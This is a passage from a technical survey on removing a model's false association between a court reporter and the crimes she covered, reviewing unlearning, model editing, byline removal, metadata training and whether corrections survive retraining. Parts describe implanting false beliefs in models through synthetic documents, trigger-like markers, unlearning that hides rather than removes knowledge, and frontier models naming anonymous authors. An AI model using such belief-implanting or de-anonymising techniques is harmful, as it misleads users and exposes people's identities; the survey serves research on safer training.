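AlphaEdit did well on pretrained facts but destroyed most of the fine-tuned facts it should have kept. Gradient ascent did tolerably on fine-tuned facts but left the model useless after unlearning pretrained ones. The two sets of facts also differ in subject and size, so these differences may not be due only to when the model learned them.

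AlphaEdit also handled reworded questions best. Its score on the facts to forget rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while the score for WISE rose from 0.28 to 0.46. But any answer without the original words counts as forgetting. After one AlphaEdit edit, the model answered the question about *Pride and Prejudice* with a length of time. Li and colleagues got more sensible refusals by first having the model write a refusal suited to each question. ROME and MEMIT, which had badly damaged the model, worked much better when the researchers combined five questions into one edit with a single refusal.

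A refusal could still hurt Lindt. Rezaei and colleagues note that it may reveal that a developer has removed something. "I can't provide information about Mara Lindt's convictions" practically implies that she has some. The refusal could also spread to questions about her birthplace and employer, because those prompts share her key.

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, object to refusals on principle. If the goal is the counterfactual model, a refusal is right only where that model would refuse too. Suppose a model trained without the 400 reports would use the other 30 pages to answer "court reporter" 40% of the time. If unlearning leaves only 5% for all answers other than a refusal, its output must differ from the counterfactual model's by at least 35 percentage points:

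difference ≥ ρ − α

ρ is the probability that the counterfactual model gives to the suppressed answers, and α is the probability they still have after unlearning. If unlearning suppresses too few answers, the model can still express the false claim in other words.

Cong and colleagues try to avoid both faults with two small helper models. In Lindt's case, the first would learn from her reports and the retained pages most similar to them, and the second from those retained pages alone. When the main model answers a question, the system subtracts the first helper's scores for each possible next token and adds the second's. On questions where forgotten and retained material overlapped, this reduced leaks of forgotten content by 22.2% compared with an earlier method. The main model's weights do not change, so the association would return whenever someone ran the model without the helpers.

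### How much should the model forget?

Even with editing methods, it is hard to decide what counts as unwanted knowledge. Hossain and Kagal (2025) tested these methods in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. They tried three kinds of replacement answer: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an evasive answer that acknowledged the topic.

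Only two combinations passed the statistical test for similarity to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. One was ROME with "dummy", but the model's general usefulness score fell to 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the model that had never seen the authors. The other, which puts examples of wrong answers in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, scored 0.47. WISE kept the model useful but did not make it forget, and none of the four standard unlearning methods passed. ROME had to make an edit for every question about a tenth of the authors, so one correction about Lindt should do much less damage.

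Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, compared how far the two approaches spread through linked facts. They arranged facts from four school subjects in hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific examples, and changed facts at different levels in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. AlphaEdit represented editing and a method named ReLearn represented unlearning. In open-ended answers, they recorded these failure rates:

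| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remained | 20% | 35% |
| Change spread to facts that should stay | 35% | 15% |
| New and related facts contradicted each other | 30% | 12% |
| Performance fell on unrelated tasks | 18% | 10% |

Editing therefore tended to change too much and unlearning too little, so an edit would be more likely to alter Lindt's birthplace, and unlearning more likely to leave her invented prison sentence in place. The study is less clear on which facts are most at risk, because it describes excessive spread as worse for broad concepts in one place and worse for specific facts in another.

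Luo and colleagues also use "unlearning" in an unusual sense. Their version trains the model towards a replacement fact, so it is more like correcting the model with new documents than like gradient ascent or NPO. They compare only one method of each kind, so their results may reflect the difference between AlphaEdit and ReLearn more than the difference between editing and unlearning in general.

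### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

RESTOR and TOFU add the unwanted knowledge to an already trained model shortly before removing it. *PULSE* (2025) criticises several common benchmarks for this, because a real unlearning request may concern something the model learned in pretraining.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the unlearning of fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in two models that process both images and text. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, then fine-tuned the models on the invented ones. When they applied NPO with identical settings to both kinds of knowledge, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

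They also ranked nine methods on real, pretrained knowledge, after tuning each one separately. NPO, which did best in RESTOR, came last in both models. It lowered LLaVA's score for written answers without images from 70.5 to 22.8 on the things to forget and from 68.8 to 23.5 on the things to keep, so it damaged both about equally.

Chew and colleagues give a theoretical reason. A developer can undo fine-tuning at no cost to other knowledge by returning to the weights from before it. Pretrained knowledge offers no such earlier model, and under certain assumptions the loss of other knowledge is at least:

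loss ≥ μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

- γ is how far the score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall.
- K is the most that this score can change per unit of change in the weights, so the weights must move by at least γ/K.
- μ sets how quickly the damage to other knowledge grows with the square of that distance.
- ε₀ limits how much the same movement could improve other knowledge.

The result is positive only if ε₀ is small enough, and Chew and colleagues concede that the assumption behind μ is strong. Removing one association about one reporter may require only a small γ, in which case the formula can give a negative value, which provides no guarantee. The result does not prove that correcting the association for Lindt using little compute is impossible.

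By contrast, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues cite research in which documents from late in training were the hardest to unlearn. Both findings could be true. Later training may weaken a fact that appeared only briefly and early, while knowledge of a famous landmark comes from many documents throughout pretraining. Lindt's 400 reports fall somewhere between these two cases. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) cites an experiment in which facts that appeared more often in training were harder to unlearn, and removing them did more damage.

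RESTOR's set-up made recovery unusually easy. RESTOR put the false facts into small added matrices, and the unlearning methods adjusted matrices of the same kind. Deleting the added matrices would have restored the clean model exactly. The model had also learned the true facts first, in weights that the false training did not change. In Lindt's case, the model learned the false association and the true information about her together during pretraining, in the same weights.

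RESTOR shows that a model can retain a true answer while giving a false one, and that making a model drop an answer is much easier than making it answer correctly. Neither finding depends on the model having learned the false facts recently. But NPO's success in RESTOR is weak evidence that it could remove an association that built up over months of pretraining. The failures are more informative. If no method could repair the swapped names when those passages were the last thing the model had learned, there is little reason to expect these methods to separate Lindt's name from 400 trials that the model learned along with everything else.

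## Metadata experiments: removing bylines and labelling sources

Unlearning methods struggle to separate Mara Lindt's name from 400 trials once a model has learned both. Separating them before training is easier, because in 375 of the reports her name appears only in the byline. A developer training a new model could change those bylines and keep the rest of the text, so the model would still learn the verdicts and sentences. Simon Thorne, the Cardiff lecturer who wrote about Martin Bernklau's case, proposed a correction of this kind.

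No published experiment appears to have removed bylines from training data and then measured a false association about the author. The available evidence comes from experiments with other metadata, such as web addresses and reliability labels, and from tests of whether models can recognise authors without a byline.

### What a byline teaches

The effect of a byline depends on its position. Let n be the reporter's name and x₁, …, x_T the tokens of the report. With the byline above the report, training tries to make this sum small:

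−log p(n) − Σ log p(xₜ | n, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With the byline below the report, the sum is:

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p(n | x₁, …, x_T)

In the first sum, n helps to predict every token of the report. In the second, the model learns to predict her name from the whole trial.

For a perfect predictor the two sums would be equal, because p(n) p(x | n) = p(x) p(n | x). Real models often learn an association in only one direction. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on short definitions that gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. When the definition put the alias after the famous name, the model did very poorly at saying whom the alias stood for.

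The question "What was Mara Lindt convicted of?" gives her name and asks for the crime, so bylines above the reports are more likely to cause a false answer than bylines below them. Bylines below would matter more for "Who carried out the stabbing?" However, developers often pack several documents into one training sequence. Unless they block attention between documents, a byline at the end of one report can also act like a byline above the next document.

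### Four ways to change the byline

A developer can delete the byline, keep it but not train on it, replace it with a neutral token, or turn it into an explicit field such as "Reporter: Mara Lindt". These changes differ in which of a token's two roles they affect. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separate the roles by writing the training sum with two copies of the text:

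−Σ log p(yₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁; θ)

Here y contains the targets, which the model learns to predict, and c contains the context, which it uses to predict them. In ordinary training both are the same text. For a byline above the report, the four changes have these effects:

| Change | Is her name a target? | Is her name context for the report? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the byline | No | No |
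| Keep it but do not train on it | No | Yes |
| Replace it with a neutral token | No | No |
| Turn it into a "Reporter:" field | Yes | Yes, with her role stated |

Keeping the byline but leaving it out of the loss works only if the byline comes after the report. In that position, the model can't use the reporter's name to predict anything in the report, so leaving the name out of the loss has almost the same effect as deleting it. If the byline came before the report, the name would still help the model predict the crimes.

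Yuan and colleagues measured how much the context role matters by replacing about 10% of the tokens in a model's training text with wrong ones, in the targets, the context or both. Plausible wrong tokens did less damage than random ones as targets but more as context. Leaving the plausible wrong tokens out of the loss did not reduce the damage, even though the researchers knew where each one was. Adding a flag to the input that marked them as unreliable undid about 40% of the damage. The 40% may not apply to Lindt, because a byline is not a wrong word. But changing the loss alone evidently can't remove what a model learns from context.

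Slocum and colleagues deliberately used the same effect. The marker above their synthetic documents was meant to make the model bring up the content mostly after seeing the marker. A byline that the developer keeps but does not train on could work the same way, with "Mara Lindt" triggering text about crimes.

A neutral token, like the placeholder that Rathi and Radford used for medical terms, avoids this. Placeholders make the surrounding text less coherent, but a byline loses little, because a model can still recognise "By [hidden]" as a byline. The developer could also use the placeholder in the 25 reports that name Lindt in the body. That would remove her name from all 400 reports, but it would change their content as well as their metadata, so the model would no longer learn whom the defendant shouted at in the corridor.

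Of the four changes, only the explicit field keeps her name and adds information. It states the relation that the model got wrong, which might help if the model learned to pair her name with the crime without learning how they were related. However, her name would still come before every account of a stabbing, so the field would help only if the model learned to use the word "Reporter".

### Training with web addresses

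The largest experiments on metadata use web addresses, which developers already have for most of their documents. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, each document has its website's address above it, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The model reads the address but is not trained to predict it. The last 10% of training omits the addresses so that the model learns to work without them.

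A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten general tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used 33% less data. Without the final phase, a model that saw addresses throughout its training scored only 50.3% when the test questions came without them. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, because pretraining is expensive, but they found gains in models with 600 million to 8 billion weights and on three collections of web text.

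The addresses also gave users a way to influence the answers. The researchers put a suitable address above each test question, in some cases an invented one such as "factquizmaster.com". This raised MeCo's average to 57.2% but barely changed the ordinary model's, from 55.7% to 55.8%. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Address above the question | MeCo's score on a test of common sense |
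|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6% |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9% |

MeCo's final training phase had 16 billion tokens without addresses, and the model still responded to addresses afterwards. A model that had learned to expect crimes after "Mara Lindt" would probably still do so after a similar phase without Lindt's bylines, so the developer would have to train without them from the start.

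In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, and the model again averaged 56.7%. The addresses therefore didn't need to mean anything, as long as they showed which documents belonged together. If a developer replaced "Mara Lindt" in every byline with a neutral token such as "Author 4417", the code would still group her 400 reports. In the 25 reports with her name in the body, the code and the name would appear together, and the model might connect them. A single placeholder for all reporters would avoid this.

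Even a placeholder without any meaning may affect training. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, put five new, empty tokens above every document, and the model's average on nine tests rose from 46.7% to 47.1%. They also compared metadata above the text, which the model did not train on, with metadata below it, which the model learned to predict:

| Metadata | Average with metadata above | Average with metadata below |
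|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Rough quality score | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Detailed label for topic and format | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The differences are small, and the tests measure general ability, not what the model says about anyone. Still, the results suggest that detailed metadata, which a reporter's name resembles, has more influence when placed above the text than below it. Fan and colleagues also noticed that the last part of a web address often summarises the page, which makes the text easier to predict. A newspaper article's address may contain the headline or the reporter's name, so a developer who trains with full addresses should check them as well as the bylines.

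### Metadata and short questions

Most questions about Lindt would be short and lack a "Reporter:" field. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that training with metadata can make models worse at handling short prompts without metadata.

The researchers trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels of rules with two options per level, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The metadata above a string revealed the options used at one, three or all five levels. Half of the training strings had blank tokens in place of metadata. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a new string, without metadata, and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

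| Levels revealed in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given | 50 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with detailed metadata failed almost completely. Probes showed that these models could not tell which rules applied from so little text, whereas the model trained without metadata could. With longer beginnings, the gap mostly disappeared, and some of the models trained with metadata did slightly better. Average prediction loss would not have revealed the problem, because it was about the same for all the models when they were tested without metadata.

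By analogy, a model trained with "Reporter:" fields might identify Lindt's role correctly when the field is present but not when asked only "Who is Mara Lindt?" Omitting the field from some of her reports might not be enough, since half of the strings in this experiment also lacked metadata. The analogy is loose, because inferring a grammar from symbols is a different task from recalling someone's profession. A final training phase without fields, like MeCo's, might also help. But a developer who tries the explicit field should test it mainly with short questions.

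### Do models learn less from text with a warning label?

A developer could also label the reports, for example with a note that the author had no part in the events. Such a label works only if it changes what the model learns from the text below it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that labels can affect how well a model learns from its training documents. In the first stage, each definition of an alias began with one of two random tags. One tag marked reliable definitions, which agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and the other marked unreliable definitions, which contradicted them. In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions with the same tags but without questions and answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

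The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned in the first stage how useful each one was. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew with the size of the model. It was also somewhat erratic, since in one test definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result.

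Slocum and colleagues put a plain-English notice above every synthetic document saying that it was there to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also pointed out which parts were untrue. Both notices clearly weakened the implanted beliefs only for egregious claims, such as the false law of gravity, and had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods. A more conspicuous notice, which called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan", did no better. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised them as false.

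One change did prevent the false beliefs. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction above each conversation to pretend that the false facts were true. When prompted without the instruction, the trained model no longer gave the false version. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

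Slocum and colleagues also varied the credibility of the people in the documents. They replaced the invented experts and institutions with famous ones, with other invented ones or with none at all, and the model's beliefs were about equally strong in each case. A model's beliefs may therefore depend little on who makes or endorses a claim, which is the kind of information a byline provides.

These results are easier to reconcile if a label works only when it helps the model predict the training data. The random tags in the first stage helped the model predict the answers to questions. The plain-English warnings didn't help it predict anything, because every document about a given false fact had one and no other document was easier to predict by taking the warning into account. If this explanation is right, a "Reporter:" field on Lindt's reports alone would do little. The developer would have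 to add the field to many journalists' reports, and other documents would have to confirm that the people named in it are journalists.

Marking the reports as unreliable would be a mistake because everything in them is true. If the label worked, the model would learn less about the trials. The label also might not weaken the false association much. In the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model partly learned the contradictory definitions even though they made its answers slightly worse. The researchers think the alias and the famous name became associated simply because they appeared side by side, as Lindt's name and the crimes do in the reports.

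### Recognising an author without a byline

Removing a byline does not necessarily make a text anonymous. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The texts were either private or newer than most of the models, so the models could not simply have memorised who wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best:

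| Type of text | Correct author named by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Peer reviews in Nature Portfolio journals | 78% |
| Private peer reviews contributed by six researchers | 56% |
| Anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference | 55% |
| New research papers on language processing (any co-author) | 46% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 31% |

Some authors revealed their identity by citing their own work. Of 1,559 public peer reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and most of those included the reviewer's name in the citation. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the reviews with self-citations and 17% of those without. Self-citation explains less of the result for research papers, where the model named a co-author of 72% of the papers with self-citations and 42% of those without.

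The subject of a text is also a clue to who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, only five keywords about each of 34 papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. For 12% of the papers, one of the two was a co-author. This rose to 53% when the model saw the title and abstract. When it saw the full text and had to name an author, it was right for 76% of the papers. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that a model could pick out authors from their research focus and the way they framed a problem. When the candidates came from unrelated fields, the model kept the true author on its list in 84.1% of cases. Subject alone might identify Lindt if she were the only reporter who covered her town's court.

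But the models mostly recognised people whose writing they had probably seen during training. Fable 5.2 named 69% of Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in a forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those with none. Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it described as unfamiliar. A model trained without Lindt's bylines would have almost no text under her name to learn her style from, so it would probably not recognise her unsigned reports.

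The risk is greater if the developer misses some bylines. The model might learn enough about Lindt's style and subjects from twenty signed reports to recognise her work in the other 380. Training on an unsigned report could then strengthen the link between her and the crime, even though her name is absent, because the model represents the report as probably hers. No experiment has shown that this happens. Fan and colleagues found that a probe on the model's hidden state could identify which of 13 authors had written a Guardian article after at most 100 tokens. In the later layers the probe was right every time, though they call the task relatively easy, and a byline left in the text would make it trivial.

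A developer might check for such a link by asking the finished model who wrote an unsigned report. A correct answer would show that the link exists, but a refusal would prove little. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Anthropic's coding tool, and for only 14 when they used the programming interface. Rewriting the reports would not be a reliable safeguard. After another model paraphrased the texts to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments fell from 16.8% to 10.4%, but it still correctly attributed about 27 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, compared with 32 before.

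### Arguments for and against removing the bylines

The main argument for removing Lindt's bylines is that her name appears with a crime far more often there than anywhere else. If the false association comes mostly from bylines, removing them should weaken it with little effect on anything else the model learns.

The main argument against removing the bylines is that they are also the best evidence that she is a reporter. Of the 55 documents that would still name her, 45% are crime reports that mention her in the body with no explanation of why she was there. The model may become less likely to call her a criminal, but also less likely to call her a journalist.

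Lindt would also lose credit for her work. The programmer Justine Tunney made a similar complaint in *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship* (2024). She writes that her name is at the top of thousands of public code files, but when she asked Claude what code she had written, it had no information about her code, only about a protest she had attended 13 years earlier. Tunney's guess is that AI companies strip programmers' names from code as personal data, though the model may just have learned little from those lines. A model trained without Lindt's bylines could give a similarly distorted picture of her, including that a defendant shouted at her but not that she wrote 400 reports. Tunney adds that the licence on her code requires users to keep her name, so removing a byline may sometimes break a text's terms of use.

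Removing all bylines from the training data to protect every court reporter might make a model worse at telling the author from the defendant when it finds pages with bylines through web search. MeCo's results give this some support, since the model trained with web addresses made better use of them in prompts than the ordinary model did. Removing only one reporter's bylines would not have this drawback, because the model would still see everyone else's.

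If the developer deletes the bylines, they could keep some of the lost information by adding a page that says Mara Lindt is a court reporter who wrote the newspaper's trial reports between certain dates. This would credit her without putting her name above each crime. Listing her headlines on the page would put her name next to the crimes again. One page might also be too little to teach the model anything, given how many documents the belief experiments needed.

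A fairly small experiment could compare these options. Researchers could write trial reports by several hundred invented reporters and randomly assign each reporter to one version: a byline above the report, a byline below it, no byline, a byline that is kept but not trained on, a shared placeholder, or a "Reporter:" field. One training run could include all the versions, because each reporter would have a different name. The researchers could then ask the model about every reporter, count how often it called them criminals or journalists, and check whether it still gave the correct verdicts. Adding reporters whose names also appeared in the body of some reports would show how much those mentions contribute to the false association after the bylines are removed.

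## Durability tests: whether a correction survives further training

Later training could bring back the error about Mara Lindt in three ways:

- Fine-tuning on unrelated text wears away an edit.
- Training on related text revives a fact that unlearning had only suppressed.
- New training data teach a model the association again.

### Edits after unrelated fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models, fine-tuned them for another purpose and then tested the edits again. They compared 254 configurations, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND on two GPT models and two Llama models, with up to 10,000 edits at a time. Most of the fine-tuning used common-sense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. Some runs changed all the weights, while others trained small added matrices with LoRA or its variant DoRA.

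These are some of the results on zsRE, a collection of questions for which an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's first choice:

| Model | Editing method | Edits | Success before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 100 | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 1,000 | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
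| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1,000 | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |

The paper's results table contains several drops larger than the one from 93.2% to 50.5%, which its text calls the largest. For example, on CounterFact, where the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one, full fine-tuning after 100 AlphaEdit edits reduced GPT-2 XL's success rate from 100% to 19%.

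Full fine-tuning barely affected 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, although LoRA removed some of them. Averaged over the zsRE settings, full fine-tuning reduced the edits' success rate by 74% in Llama 2 but by only 4.5% in GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger matrices make its edits more robust, but the models differ in many other ways. A developer can't assume that an edit that lasted in one model will last in another.

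AlphaEdit's edits usually decayed more than MEMIT's, and its main advantage may be the cause. AlphaEdit writes new facts into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Later training can overwrite those directions without making the model's other predictions worse, so the training loss does nothing to preserve the edit.

Whether an edit survives also depends on the fine-tuning data. With 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, the success rate was 89.9% after fine-tuning on common-sense questions and 75.6% after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a collection of multi-step factual questions. HotpotQA gave the lower rate in five of six comparisons. Fine-tuning a model on news or encyclopedia articles might therefore be more likely to undo the correction about Lindt than training it to solve puzzles.

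An average success rate can hide edits that stop working if others start to work. Cheng and colleagues therefore also counted how many successful edits failed after fine-tuning, but some of their counts can't be right. In GPT-J, 99.1% of 10,000 MEMIT edits worked on CounterFact before fine-tuning with DoRA, and 94.5% worked afterwards. At most about 6% of the successful edits could have failed, but the paper reports 21%.

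### Edited facts compared with ordinary facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts that nobody edited. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares this forgetting with the loss of edits. Wen and Zhang chose 50 facts to edit and 100 to leave alone, all of which the model originally answered correctly and with some confidence. They removed text about these facts from the fine-tuning data so that the data could neither contradict the edits nor reinforce the unedited facts.

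These results are for Llama 3 (8 billion weights) after it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. MALMEN, like MEND, trains a separate network to compute the edits.

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Ordinary facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The nearly equal figures for MALMEN are weak evidence that edited facts survive fine-tuning as well as ordinary ones. The share of ordinary facts the model retained fell from 100% to about 80% when the researchers made the edit, and fine-tuning hardly changed it further. The share of edited facts started at 100% and fell during fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning without any edit left a similar share of ordinary facts, so perhaps a fifth of them were so fragile that any change to the model would remove them.

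Further training can undo an edit even when the edited model gives the new answer with high probability. ROME made GPT-2 XL answer that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 99.2%. Before the edit, the model had given the true answer, Microsoft, a probability of 25.8%. After the edited model was trained for two passes through a sample of web text, its three most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

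Microsoft did not return either. Wen and Zhang found that when an edit was lost, the model usually gave a related term and rarely the original answer. Cheng and colleagues report the same tendency. In one of their examples, an edit from Paris to Philadelphia decayed to London, though in another the original answer came back. This tendency only partly helps Lindt, because the related terms after "Mara Lindt was convicted of" are other crimes.

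An edit can leave the old fact in the weights even if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't bring it back. Holmov and colleagues recovered most of the original answers with a mask.

Wen and Zhang suggest that ordinary facts last longer because the model learned them from many different phrasings and stores them across many layers, whereas an edit usually relies on one phrasing and a few layers. If so, varied synthetic documents should give a more durable correction than an edit, but neither group tested this.

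A developer could also try to protect an edit by not training the edited layer. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the model kept edited facts about as well as ordinary ones. But freezing most of the layers makes it harder to teach the model anything new.

Cheng and colleagues concluded the opposite, that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removes more edits than fine-tuning every layer. In Llama 2, the success of 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 96% to 72% when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers, whereas they report 98% after fine-tuning every layer. But their main results table gives 66% with LoRA and 61% with DoRA for the same model, editing method and number of edits, so the comparison is doubtful. Training the unedited layers still clearly did some damage. Wen and Zhang found less damage when the trained layers were farther from the edit,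 which might explain why freezing worked better for them.

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

With unlearning, the worry is less that a new answer will fade than that the old one is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for this. One of their datasets consisted of major events of the 20th century and the years in which they happened:

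1. Apply an unlearning method to all the dates.
2. Divide the dates at random into a training set T and a test set V.
3. Train the model on T.
4. Ask it about V.

The year of one event does not reveal the year of another. If training on T makes the model answer V correctly, the dates in V must have survived in the weights, and the training only made the model willing to give them. The score compares the unlearned model with the original:

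recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3. The first combined gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text, and the second trained the model on wrong answers. The third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's hidden states when it processes the unwanted subject. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the rest of the model. The methods had therefore hidden most of the information instead of removing it.

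The results differed for facts the researchers had recently added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years of invented people. RMU again mostly hid these facts, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. This is another reason to doubt that tests on recently added facts show how well unlearning works on associations from pretraining, like the one about Lindt.

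A high recovery rate is stronger evidence than a low one. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not uncover the others, so a low rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone. They tested a difficult case by putting birth years into one half of the layers and then training the other half to hide them. Accuracy was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after retraining.

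The test also depends on the facts in T and V being independent, and facts that look unrelated may not be. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a model older than the TOFU benchmark, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen anything about them. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped the model guess. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, researchers might have concluded that it still remembered the authors.

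Lindt's case has a more basic problem. It involves only one removed association, so there is nothing to put in T. A developer would need a group of similar errors, such as false claims that 50 reporters were convicted of crimes. After correcting all of them, the developer could train the model to repeat 40 of the false claims and then ask it about the other ten reporters. But this training might lead the model to call any reporter a criminal, so the developer would also have to ask for the specific crimes and ask about reporters outside the experiment.

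Developers would not normally retrain a model on its old errors, but ordinary training text might also bring them back. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), studies consistently find that training on a small part of the unlearned data, or on related data, can quickly bring back much of the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. On the WHP benchmark, training on the text with the least relevant topic brought back about as much as training on more relevant text, and the sentences in both were about equally similar to the removed text. If this holds for single associations, training on sentences of the form "X was convicted of Y" might revive the error about Lindt even if none of them named her.

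### Relearning speed

A model trained on Lindt's reports after a correction may start calling her a criminal again. This could be because the old association survived or because the model has learned it anew. Deeb and Roger note that the number of training steps it takes is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline is a model that never trained on the source documents, which gives the ratio:

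relative resistance = training the corrected model needs / training the never-exposed model needs

The corrected model and a model without the knowledge train on the same text until they reach the same score. The ratio is the amount of training the corrected model needed divided by the amount the other model needed. A ratio well below 1 suggests that a trace of the knowledge survived the correction and helped the model relearn it faster. If the ratio is near 1, the corrected model learned as slowly as the model without the knowledge.

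A model's answers alone cannot reveal whether it keeps a trace of what it once learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until both models assigned almost the same probabilities to text in either language. When they next trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

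Lee and colleagues turned this into a remedy. They applied an unlearning method first and then trained a new model from random weights to copy the unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model behaved like its teacher but usually relearned the removed skills much more slowly. They also tried a cheaper version, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of an entirely new one:

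starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old weights, but the repair then takes more computing. At its strongest, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing. Companies often distil large models into smaller ones, so if a correction about Lindt is made before that step, the old trace might not carry over to the smaller model. But the smaller model is trained to reproduce all of the large model's outputs. If certain prompts still led the large model to describe Lindt as a murderer, and those prompts appeared during distillation, the smaller model could learn the error.

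In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues compared relearning after several kinds of removal. They trained 254-million-weight models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology, a harmless test topic. Their own method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic. During training, articles labelled as biology can change only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end.

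They then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had seen everything from the start:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens | Relative resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter, which removed biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 0.93 |
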